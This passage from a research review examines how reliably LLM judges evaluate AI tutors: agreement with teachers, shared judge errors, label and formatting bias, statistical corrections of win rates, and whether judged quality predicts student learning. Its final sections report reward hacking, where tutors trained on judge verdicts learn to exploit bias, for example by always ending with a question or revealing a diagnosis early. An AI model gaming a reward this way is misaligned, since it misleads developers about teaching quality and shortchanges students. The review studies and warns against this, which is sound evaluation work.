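The LLM judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the last of which is also KMP-Dialogue's judge. Each compared every pair of conversations in both orders, and a reversal counted as a tie. All three significantly preferred the PATS tutor to both of the others. Their agreement on individual pairs was much weaker, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.41. (This was Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and it treated each judge's two orders as separate raters.)

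The researchers then recruited 120 teachers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to compare 200 pairs of conversations. With ties counted as half a win, the teachers preferred the PATS tutor to one of the simpler tutors 54.7% of the time and to the other 54.3% of the time. Their agreement with one another was very low (kappas of 0.14 and 0.16). Only 42% of the participants passed the attention checks, which told them to pick a particular option. The researchers excluded those who failed but still doubted the remaining results.

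Inattention may not be the only reason for the low agreement. The instructions told teachers to pick the tutor that adapted better to the student's personality, but the question on the screen asked which conversation gave a better overall learning experience. A teacher could reasonably pick a different tutor on each criterion. The instructions also said that some tutors would use strategies such as role-play with outgoing students, which may have encouraged teachers to favour tutors that used these strategies.

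Rooein and colleagues therefore hired four expert teachers, from the United States, India, Switzerland and Italy. The teachers compared 40 pairs, 20 for each of the simpler tutors. Three teachers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. This time they answered five specific questions, about topics such as motivation and empathy.

The expert teachers favoured the PATS tutor on all five criteria. When it was compared with the simplest tutor, the teachers and the LLM judges gave PATS similar win rates on motivation and support (85% to 90%) and on suiting the student's personality (75% to 85%). They differed more on whether the tutor responded proactively, where the teachers gave PATS 75% and the judges gave it between 45% and 65%. With 20 pairs, a difference of ten percentage points is two pairs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

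Whether the LLM judges look accurate therefore depends on which teachers they are compared with. Their ratings were close to the four experts' on most questions, but much more positive than the Prolific teachers'. The expert study is more trustworthy, because the questions were clearer and the researchers chose the teachers carefully. But it is very small, and one of the four experts had no more than two years' experience.

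The Prolific result also has some value. The PATS tutor's win rate of 54.7% could mean that many teachers were guessing. If attentive teachers would choose it 75% of the time and the rest guessed, about four in five were guessing. The win rate could equally mean that the teachers read carefully and found the tutors almost equally good. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by showing some teachers the same pair twice, since people who are guessing will often contradict themselves.

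### What is the standard when teachers disagree?

When raters disagreed, the studies used different rules to decide what counted as the right answer. Shi and colleagues let another person decide, Zhao and colleagues recorded a tie, and Rooein and colleagues took a majority vote. Each rule produces a single verdict, so the judge gets no credit for agreeing with a teacher who was outvoted.

A judge's agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the human raters agreed with one another, which Shi and colleagues don't report. If their two raters agreed on 95% of verdicts, a judge that matches the final answer on 89.8% is noticeably worse than a person. If the raters agreed on only 80%, the judge may be as good as either of them, and the fifth person decided the "correct" answer for one verdict in five. Zheng and colleagues did compare the two rates in their early work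 on chat assistants.

Averaging several raters' scores makes the standard more reliable, but it can hide how much the raters disagree. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, experienced tutors scored 40 responses to mathematics mistakes on a scale from 0 to 10, with six tutors scoring each response. The researchers divided the responses into two sets and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ mostly because of the responses rather than the raters. It was 0.81 for one set and 0.77 for the other, which the paper describes as good.

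Those figures are for the average of six tutors. The reliability of a single tutor can be calculated from them:

reliability of one rater = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

where *R* is the reliability of the average and *k* is the number of raters. For the first set, this is 0.81 / (6 − 5 × 0.81), or about 0.42. For the second, it is about 0.36. An evaluator who replaced the six tutors with one of them would have a much poorer standard, and a good judge would seem to disagree with it often.

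The same study shows that disagreement among human raters doesn't always explain a judge's poor performance. The tutors' average scores were about as reliable for usefulness (0.82 in both sets) as for how caring a response was (0.81 and 0.78), but the language model's scores correlated with theirs much less on usefulness (0.62) than on caring. Random disagreement among the tutors would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.91, the square root of 0.82. Most of the gap between 0.62 and a perfect correlation must therefore have another cause, most likely that the model applied a different standard of what is useful to a student.

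Teachers can also disagree for good reasons. One may give a struggling student a hint, while another may let the student struggle longer, and both may be right about the students they usually teach. In such cases, a split vote is more informative than a majority verdict. If two of three teachers prefer the tutor response, the evaluator can record two thirds of a win. The evaluator can also check whether the judge is less consistent on pairs that teachers disagree on.

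A fairer test treats the judge as one more rater. The evaluator measures how often each teacher agrees with the other teachers, then how often the judge agrees with them. If the judge agrees with the teachers as often as they agree with one another, it is about as good a rater as any one of them. Google's comparisons for LearnLM would suit this test well because about three teaching experts assessed each pair of conversations. These experts are also closer than computer science students to the people whose opinion matters. However, the judge would have to read whole conversations, so the result might not apply to single responses.

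### Why agreement between models is not enough

Teachers are expensive and disagree with each other, but checking one LLM judge against another instead is risky because models can make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each pick the better response 75% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 62.5% of pairs and both be wrong on 6.25%. If they actually agree on 90%, they must both be wrong on 20%, which is most of the 25% that each gets wrong.

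Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found something similar when models diagnosed students' mistakes. The researchers used transcripts of spoken mathematics lessons from an online tutoring company. Each of 100 excerpts ended with an answer from a student who had not yet completed the lesson's objective, and the task was to say what had gone wrong. There were five possible diagnoses:

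- the student was unsure or had a technical problem;
- the student used numbers or context from another problem;
- the student chose the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing;
- the student had a mistaken mathematical idea, which the researchers call a conceptual gap;
- the student used the right method but slipped in carrying it out.

A sixth label was for excerpts with too little information to tell.

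Two researchers who had practised on more than 500 examples independently labelled the 100 excerpts. They disagreed on 29 (kappa = 0.588), then discussed those for about an hour and a half until they agreed on a label for each. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labelled the same excerpts with the same definitions and 17 worked examples.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two people, before discussion | 0.588 |
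| Each model with the people's final answers | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| The models' majority vote with the people's final answers | 0.568 |
| Each pair of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |

The models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the people. Taking a majority vote of the three did not help, and neither did using a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with maximum reasoning. Its kappa with the people was 0.594.

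All three models diagnosed conceptual gaps too often. When the human raters found only a slip, the models diagnosed a conceptual gap 61% of the time, although there were only six such excerpts. When the raters thought there was too little information, the models still diagnosed a conceptual gap 35% of the time. In one of these excerpts, the student correctly worked out two steps of a division before the recording became unclear. The raters declined to give a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

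The models' kappas with the final answers are close to the 0.588 between the two people, but this doesn't show that the models did as well as a person, because the 0.588 measures the people's agreement with each other. If each of the 29 disputes was settled in favour of one person or the other, each person would have matched the final answers on about 85 excerpts on average, for a kappa of about 0.8. That figure is too high for a fair comparison, because the two people wrote the final answers themselves. It would have been better to compare the models with a third person who had taken no part in the discussion.

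The human raters often disagreed at first, so some of their answers may also be wrong. The researchers also deliberately included many cases that are hard to tell apart, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample of mistakes. But the models' errors were mostly in the same direction, so adding more models of this kind would not average them out.

Cohn and colleagues asked the models to diagnose mistakes rather than compare tutors, so the size of the bias may be different in comparisons. Still, a judge often has to work out what a student misunderstood before it can decide which response would help. If the student who wrote 50 for 5 × 6 had just mistyped, a quick correction might be enough. A judge that assumed a conceptual gap would be more likely to prefer a tutor that explained multiplication from the beginning, and two more judges might well agree with it. One tutor interviewed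 by Cohn and colleagues warned that a child who is repeatedly corrected for a misunderstanding they don't have may start to believe they are bad at mathematics.

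## How can a judge's errors be reduced and corrected?

A majority vote among several judges doesn't remove mistakes they share. An evaluator can reduce these errors by changing the procedure, for example by removing labels or rewriting the criteria. The evaluator can also compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with people's, estimate how far the remaining errors have shifted the win rate, and correct it. Improving the procedure should come first, because correcting the win rate doesn't show a developer which of the lost comparisons were really wins.

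### Removing labels and formatting

Removing labels, such as the expert label on KMP-Dialogue's references, takes no extra work. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) measured how much labels affect recent judges. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly gave four documents scores out of 10 for writing quality, while only the filename changed. Naming an AI model as the source moved the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the effect on a single document could be much larger, and in either direction. When the filename named Claude rather than a rival, Claude scored one document 0.75 points higher and another 0.56 points lower. An evaluator therefore can't correct individual verdicts by subtracting a label's average effect.

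Even neutral authorship labels can bias a judge. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" changed which text AI judges preferred. People showed the same kind of bias, so labels should be hidden from human raters too. Even without labels, a judge may recognise a familiar style, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) leaves open whether hiding the author reliably removes the bias.

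Formatting can affect a judge's choice more than length or order does. Soumik gave five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On 30 of these pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. Soumik recommends giving both responses the same formatting before judging. In tutoring, this means converting both to plain text, unless the layout is part of the teaching, as in a table of values.

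### Choosing an unrelated judge

The judge should come from a company that built neither the tutor nor the model that wrote the references. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can test for favouritism. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* for two small models that coach dental hygiene students. For each judge, they compared the gap between the two coaches' scores with the gap under an unrelated control judge. They flagged a judge only if its gap favoured its own family, or the source of the training data, by more than chance would explain. None of the five judges was flagged.

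The same test would suit KMP-Dialogue. Gemini 2.0 Flash and an unrelated judge could compare the same few hundred pairs, and if Gemini chose the references clearly more often than the other judge did, the evaluator would use the other judge. But DeShong and colleagues had no expert grades, so passing the test shows only that the judges agree.

### Why a panel does not cancel shared errors

A panel of judges from different companies helps reduce bias when the judges make different mistakes. If one judge overvalues length and another overvalues brevity, their errors partly cancel. But combining votes doesn't remove an error that all the judges share, such as crediting a tutor with scaffolding because its response contains a question mark.

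Judges share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The design effect, which reduces the weight of overlapping criteria, also applies to judges. Here it is 1 + 2 × 0.56 = 2.12, so the three judges provide only as much evidence as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8.

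The panel's majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point better than the average member, at three times the cost. On a set of pairs about safety, the vote did worse than the average member, at 68% versus 71%. Adding weaker open models to the panel made the members' errors more independent but lowered the vote's accuracy on the first set to 91.5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports similar results with older models. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94% as a panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine judges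 agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

Panels can also make a result look more certain than it is. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote as separate evidence, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair once. Evaluators should therefore combine the panel's votes on each pair before calculating an interval. A single good judge is usually better value than a panel, and a second judge is useful mainly for finding disputed pairs for people to check.

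### Sharper criteria and reasoning first

Letting the judge reason before its verdict often helps more than a panel does. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested several changes on small Qwen 3 models. These are the averages for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters, across four kinds of comparison:

| Change to the judge | Gain in accuracy (points) | Computing cost (plain prompt = 1) |
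|---|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| A stronger model's answer as a guide | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| A rubric | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Seven worked examples | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Repeating the judgement and combining the results | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The rubric worked better than reasoning on safety questions, where the right verdict depends on an explicit policy. Some tutoring criteria, such as whether a response reveals the answer, are similar, so using a rubric and reasoning together is worth trying.

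Combining reasoning, a rubric and an order swap helps some larger judges more than others. In Soumik's test on 400 pairs of chat responses, the combination raised agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed it for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 2025 prices, it cost about $0.001 per comparison with Flash and $0.015 with Claude, or about $5 and $70 for 4,600 pairs, so price is rarely a good reason to skip these steps.

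Criteria can be made sharper without making them longer, since Petukhova and Kochmar's short guidelines worked better than their detailed ones. Finding out which criteria the judge gets wrong is more useful than adding detail. Mussabayev and colleagues generated 500 tutoring dialogues in which about half of the tutor's replies deliberately broke a rule. Their judge was right 84.4% of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 72% on adapting explanations and 77% on not revealing information to 100% on emotional intelligence. It was too strict more than twice as often as too lenient. An evaluator with results like these could rewrite the criteria with the lowest accuracy and test them again on new dialogues.

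### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Some errors will remain after these changes. To estimate their effect, the evaluator has people judge a sample of the same pairs and treats their verdicts as correct. If the only outcomes are win and not-win, with ties counted as not-wins, two numbers describe the judge:

- sensitivity is the share of true wins that the judge calls wins;
- specificity is the share of true not-wins that the judge calls not-wins.

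The observed win rate combines correctly identified wins with false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge reports a 60% win rate, with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.80, then

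true rate = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.72 = 55.6%

In 1,000 comparisons, that means about 556 true wins. The judge correctly labels 511 of them as wins, but it also labels 89 of the other 444 comparisons as wins, for a total of 600.

The correction can also raise a score. With the same error rates, an observed score of 85% becomes 90%, because when a tutor wins this often, the judge misses more wins than the few non-wins it mistakes for wins.

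*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to the win rates of six chat models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on a tenth of the pairs. The formula removed most of the bias for all six, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a poor judge. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the divisor would be 0.20, and a one-point error in the observed rate would become a five-point error in the corrected rate.

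### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, usually gives a narrower interval. It takes the judge's average over all pairs and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled sample:

corrected rate = judge's average on all pairs + average of (human − judge) on labelled pairs

For example, suppose the judge gives a tutor a win rate of 60% on 1,000 pairs. People label 200 of those pairs and give the tutor 59%, while the judge gives it 64% on the same 200. The human rate is 5 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected rate for all 1,000 pairs is 55%. This is below the 59% estimate from the human labels alone because the judge's rate was higher on the labelled pairs than on the full set, which indicates that the labelled pairs happened to favour the tutor. The method can also include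 ties, by counting each verdict as 1 for a win, ½ for a tie or 0 for a loss.

If people label a random *m* of the *N* pairs, the uncertainty is

(standard error)² = Var(*H*) / *N* + Var(*H* − *J*) × (1/*m* − 1/*N*)

where *H* is the human verdict, *J* is the judge's, and Var is the variance. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if people had labelled every pair. The second comes from labelling only some of them, and it is small when the judge usually agrees with people. For 1,000 pairs and the judge described above, with its sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.80, these are the approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points:

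| Pairs labelled | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.8 | ±12.9 | ±10.3 |
| 100 | ±9.7 | ±9.2 | ±7.4 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±6.5 | ±5.4 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±4.7 | ±4.1 |

The uncorrected win rate has a margin of only ±3.0 points, but its interval, 57% to 63%, misses the true rate of 55.6%.

With 200 human labels, the judge's verdicts are worth about 120 more, which is a useful saving but doesn't replace people. A weaker judge saves fewer labels and can even make the result worse. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), where people had labelled a tenth of the pairs, the intervals were 35 to 44 points wide with basic prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction. PPI++, a later version of prediction-powered inference, reduces the risk that a weak judge makes the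 result worse by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they agree poorly with people's. If the judge is useless, the estimate becomes the average of the human labels.

Better judges will reduce the number of human labels needed, but recent ones still often disagree with people. GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human choices between chat responses in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) argues that even a highly accurate judge can't reproduce every individual preference, so evaluators have to keep collecting some human labels.

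### Why a correction may not transfer

A judge's error rates can be measured once and reused for every tutor only if the judge makes the same errors on each. Suppose tutor B is exactly as good as tutor A, whose true win rate is 55.6%, but B often answers its own questions and the judge doesn't notice. The judge's specificity might then be 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B. B's observed win rate would be 68.9%, and correcting it with A's error rates would give 67.9%, so B would appear to be 12 points better than A.

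Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared by both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers but moderately good on Qwen's. Correcting each model separately with PPI++ put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. The same judge's error rates for the two models were much closer on mathematics questions, so a correction can also fail when the subject changes.

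A new set of references can cause the same problem. If the new references are closer in quality to the tutor's responses, more pairs will be close and the judge will probably make more mistakes. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction still works when the true win rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while prediction-powered inference does not. But in pairwise comparisons, a tutor that wins more often probably also wins by more, which makes its wins easier to recognise and so raises the judge's sensitivity. It is safer to collect new labels for each tutor, subject and set of references.

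### Which pairs should people label?

A simple random sample represents all the pairs fairly, but it may contain few of the difficult ones. A random sample of 300 cases from KMP-Dialogue, for example, would include only about 14 with Modelling as a target. The evaluator can instead divide the pairs into groups, take a random sample from each, and weight the results by each group's share of all the pairs.

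For example, the judge might give the same verdict in both orders on 800 of 1,000 pairs and reverse itself on 200. People label 100 pairs from each group. The average human-minus-judge difference is −2 points in the stable group and −15 in the other. The correct adjustment is

0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−15) = −4.6 points

An unweighted average would give −8.5 points, because it would treat close pairs as half the benchmark instead of a fifth.

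Each criterion also needs its own labels. The judge that Mussabayev and colleagues tested was too strict on six of their twelve rules and too lenient on three, so applying the same correction to all twelve would have made some scores worse. Their even mix of student behaviours ensured enough examples of rare situations, and an evaluator can do much the same by sampling equally from each teaching principle. The final sample should exclude pairs used to improve the prompt, because the judge will probably do better on them than on new ones.

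### A protocol for comparing two tutors

Here is how an evaluator might compare tutors A and B using one set of reference responses, with KMP-Dialogue's principles and criteria:

1. **Prepare the judge.** Choose a judge unrelated to either tutor or the references, turn its reasoning on, and remove labels and differences in formatting. Test the prompt on 50 student turns, then set those turns aside and leave the prompt unchanged.
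2. **Collect the responses.** Take 1,000 new student turns, each from a different dialogue, with at least 100 for each of the six principles. Give both tutors the same turns and instructions. This produces 2,000 pairs.
3. **Judge every pair in both orders.** Average the two results and count a tie as half a win. This takes 4,000 judgements.
4. **Select 300 turns for people to label.** Take 50 from each principle, half of them from turns where the judge reversed its verdict or declared a tie for either tutor. Choose at random within each group.
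5. **Ask teachers to judge them.** Two teachers independently compare each tutor's response with the reference, overall and on each criterion. They see the responses in random order, without labels or the judge's verdicts. This takes 1,200 comparisons, or 100 hours at five minutes each.
6. **Correct each tutor separately.** Apply prediction-powered inference with the group weights. Resample whole dialogues to calculate the intervals, and recalculate the correction each time. Sood warns that treating the correction as exact makes the intervals too narrow.

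The teachers' time is by far the largest cost. A cheaper version could use one teacher for most turns and add a second for 100 of them, which would still show how often teachers disagree.

The evaluator should fix the number of labels in advance. Stopping as soon as the result looks clear makes a false finding more likely, and methods that correct for early stopping need more labels. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) took about 870 labels to estimate a judge's agreement with people to within five points, while a sample of fixed size would need about 360.

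With a judge as accurate as the one in the earlier example, this protocol would give each tutor's win rate a margin of error of about 4.6 points, and the difference between them a margin of about 6.5. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Tutor A | Tutor B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate | 66% | 60% | +6 |
| Average human-minus-judge difference | −8 | −3 | −5 |
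| Corrected win rate | 58% | 57% | +1 |
| 95% interval | 53% to 63% | 52% to 62% | −6 to +8 |

Based on the judge's verdicts alone, A's six-point lead would have had a margin of error of about 4.3 points and looked convincing. After correction, the evaluator can't tell which tutor is better and should say so in the report. The tutors would have to be about nine points apart for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Detecting a smaller difference with the same probability would require more labels and student turns.

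The report should give the table along with the wins, ties and losses in each order, the share of verdicts that changed with the order, and the win rate on pairs of similar length. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each tutor, with intervals, as Fiedler recommends. If sensitivity or specificity clearly differs between the tutors, readers will know that the judge treated them differently. Reporting both figures for each criterion, and how often the teachers agreed with each other, would help a developer see which of the judge's verdicts to trust. Anyone repeating the evaluation will also need the full prompt and the exact version of the judge.

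## Do winning responses help students learn?

Even a carefully corrected win rate measures only how often teachers would prefer the tutor's response to the reference, not whether students learn more from it. The judge evaluates a single turn, without the student's reply or results on a later test.

Suppose two students both write 50 for 5 × 6. One tutor gives a hint and the other gives the answer, and both students correct the exercise a minute later. If the hint taught more, the difference would appear only when the students had to solve a problem like 7 × 6 alone. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' performance in math practice but lowered it when they later worked without the help.

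### What students do after a response

A student's next message can give an early sign of whether a response helped. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) examines students' conversations with a programming tutor. Students were most likely to continue productively after the tutor checked their work, and least likely to after it gave a direct answer. But students who get direct answers may already be more stuck or less interested, so the answers may not have caused the difference.

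Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated how directly 14,637 language-model responses helped 203 students on a university AI course. The level of help was related to what students wrote next, but it added little to predictions of their marks on three later exams. Over 95% of the responses explained or solved the problem, which left little variation to compare with exam marks. The researchers also adjusted for students' behaviour in the conversations, which would hide part of the benefit of guidance if guidance works by changing that behaviour.

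### How few studies measure learning

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutoring and recorded the strongest kind of evidence in each. These are the numbers that reached each level or a higher one:

| Evidence | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the teaching | 76 | 86% |
| Effect on a task or on the student's behaviour | 27 | 31% |
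| Learning by real students | 10 | 11% |
| Transfer to new material, or delayed retention | 1 | 1% |

Many of the studies tested only one component, such as a simulated student, and were not designed to measure learning, so these shares are not failure rates. But even among the 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured what real students learned.

The review also describes Ruffle&Riley, a tutor that students found more engaging than reading but that gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. Engagement is a common criterion in judged comparisons, and a tutor could win on it without teaching more.

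### A trial that also judged teaching quality

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people learned from AI tutors and had experts judge the same tutors' teaching materials. The study recruited 2,383 people, mostly students, to prepare for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Participants took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI or human tutor, and then took a matched test without help. A control group watched unrelated videos instead of working with a tutor.

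AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), or between one and two extra correct answers. On average, students with AI tutors gained 0.6 points less than those with human tutors, a difference small enough to meet the researchers' definition of equivalent. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the tutoring itself, because no group spent the hour working through practice questions alone.

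In a separate study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 blind comparisons of the AI models' lesson plans and practice problems. Their preferences clearly separated most of the models. But the trial detected no difference in learning among the 12 AI tutors that taught both the mathematical and verbal sections (p = 0.755).

This is a reason not to treat expert preference as a measure of learning, but it doesn't show that the tutors taught equally well. The study had about 163 sessions per tutor, and individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so two tutors would have had to differ by about five points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is almost as large as the benefit of AI tutoring over watching videos, so the study could easily have missed useful differences. The experts also judged lesson plans rather than tutoring turns, and no LLM judge took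 part.

Some of what helps students learn may not be in the text of a response, such as how quickly it arrives. In the mathematical section, students sent more messages when the tutor replied faster. Students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more on the test. These are only correlations, and they did not hold in the verbal section. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helps explain why models with poor teaching scores still matched human tutors. GPT-5.4 mini typically replied in 1.9 seconds and GPT-5.5 Pro in 31 seconds, a difference that a judge cannot detect from the text of their responses.

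How students use a tutor also matters. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe a trial by Franco and colleagues in which 572 University of Nottingham students studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes. Some could use ChatGPT freely, some received advice on using it to learn, and the rest could only browse the web. On a test without help, neither ChatGPT group scored detectably differently from the browsing group (0.04 standard deviations higher with free use and 0.12 lower with advice). The ChatGPT users had also attempted fewer practice questions. A good explanation may not help much if it leads the student to practice less.

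By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better results on supervised exams in a trial with 7,200 students, whose instructors had designed the AI tools for their own courses.

### Judged behaviour and the next question

Khan Academy, an online learning organisation, tests changes to its AI tutor in live experiments that last one or two weeks, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026). The main measure for practice exercises is next-item correctness, or how often a student who has used the tutor gets the next question right without it. An LLM judge also checks whether the tutor gave away the answer.

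Moving the tutor from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 reduced the rate of giving away answers by 97%. In another experiment, cutting back a helper program's guidance to the tutor reduced that rate by 86%. Neither change is reported to have significantly affected next-item correctness. Similar experiments had margins of error of around three percent, so these could have missed a small improvement, but a very large gain on a judged measure evidently didn't produce a large gain in performance. Cutting back the guidance also reduced students' cognitive engagement, as rated by another judge, by 18%. The researchers think that students asked for the answer more often once the tutor stopped giving it away.

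A different change did improve next-item correctness, by 2.7% with a margin of error of 2.5%. The tutor received information about the student's mastery of earlier skills and instructions to review weak ones and provide a worked example. When a student wanted help multiplying two-digit numbers, the old version asked the student to work out 30 × 40. The new version first worked through 23 × 14, then asked whether the student wanted to try the original problem. A judge that rewards questions over explanations might well score the old version higher.

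### Training on a judge's verdicts

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train a tutor, by making the responses that win more likely. This is riskier than using the judge only for testing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the total score, regardless of which part of the score increases. Noise tends to average out, but the tutor can learn to exploit bias because it is consistent.

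For example, suppose a judge gives a tutor a 60% win rate when the tutor's responses end with a question and 40% when they don't, although the teaching is equally good. If half of the responses end with a question, the tutor wins 50% of the time. Training could teach the tutor to end every response with a question, even one it has just answered. Its win rate would then rise to 60% without any improvement in teaching. A correction based on human verdicts from before the training would not remove this increase, because the judge was not overrating the tutor then.

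In *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a tutor for medical education learned to reveal the diagnosis early when its reward emphasised whether a group of students eventually reached the right one. The developers then scored safety and teaching separately, so that a good score on one could not make up for failing on the other. Similarly, *PEARL* (2026), which trains a tutor on a judge's teaching rubric, gives no positive reward unless the tutor completes the lesson. These safeguards help with shortcuts that developers have anticipated, but a tutor may find others.

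*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) tested whether tuning a model to a teaching metric improves its teaching. For each invented learner, a model planned five activities and made five choices about each, such as how much support to give. A fixed table scored each choice from −1 to 1 for how well it suited the learner, and the plan's score was the average.

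The researchers scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for 2,000 learners and picked 30 of the lowest-scoring. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on corrected plans for 589 learners, including those 30. Thirty-one educators rated the original and new plans without knowing which had changed. For the 30 learners, the metric rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

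The metric scores each activity separately and assumes that the learner never changes. The choices that score best for the first activity therefore also score best for the other four, so the highest-scoring plan repeats them in all five. The tuned model did this in every case, including for 200 learners it had not seen in training. Educators who complained about the repetition rated the new plans 2.2 on average, while the other educators rated them 3.2.

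The repetition probably explains only part of the fall. The tuned model also described the activities in stock phrases copied from its training data, which the educators may have disliked. Even before the tuning, the educators didn't agree much with the metric, and they rated the 30 low-scoring plans about as highly as the eight with the best scores (4.46 and 4.39). But nearly all of their ratings were 4 or 5, which left little room for a difference. The study shows clearly how tuning to a metric can produce bad plans, but it is weaker evidence that a metric that educators trust would fail as badly.

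A win rate averaged over single turns has the same weakness as a fixed table, although the table is not an LLM judge either. If a guiding question beats the reference at every point in a conversation, a tutor gets the best score by always asking one. A student who received five such questions and no explanation might well give up. The judge would not detect this habit in KMP-Dialogue or MathTutorBench, because the earlier turns come from another tutor. KMP-Dialogue reduces the problem by setting different principles for different turns, but MathTutorBench's scaffolding tasks always favour questions and hints. This may be one reason a version of Sherpa won 65% of its comparisons with human teachers while barely improving its simulated students' results.

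A developer who trains a tutor on one judge's verdicts should therefore test it with a measure that was not used in training. For example, teachers could compare whole conversations without knowing which tutor produced them, though it would be better to test what students can do alone.

### Using a judge to prepare for a trial

Trials are too expensive to run for every version of a tutor. Northcutt and colleagues offered participants $50 per session, so payments alone came to about $123,000 for the 2,469 sessions they analysed, and the study took two months. An LLM judge can compare thousands of responses in an afternoon for the price of one or two of those sessions.

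Screening tutors with a judge first can also make a trial more informative. With gains as variable as those in StudentBench, a trial would need about 470 sessions per tutor for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two tutors. Testing 12 tutors would take about 5,600 sessions and $280,000 in payments. If a judge first reduced the list to three, the trial would take about 1,400 sessions and $70,000.

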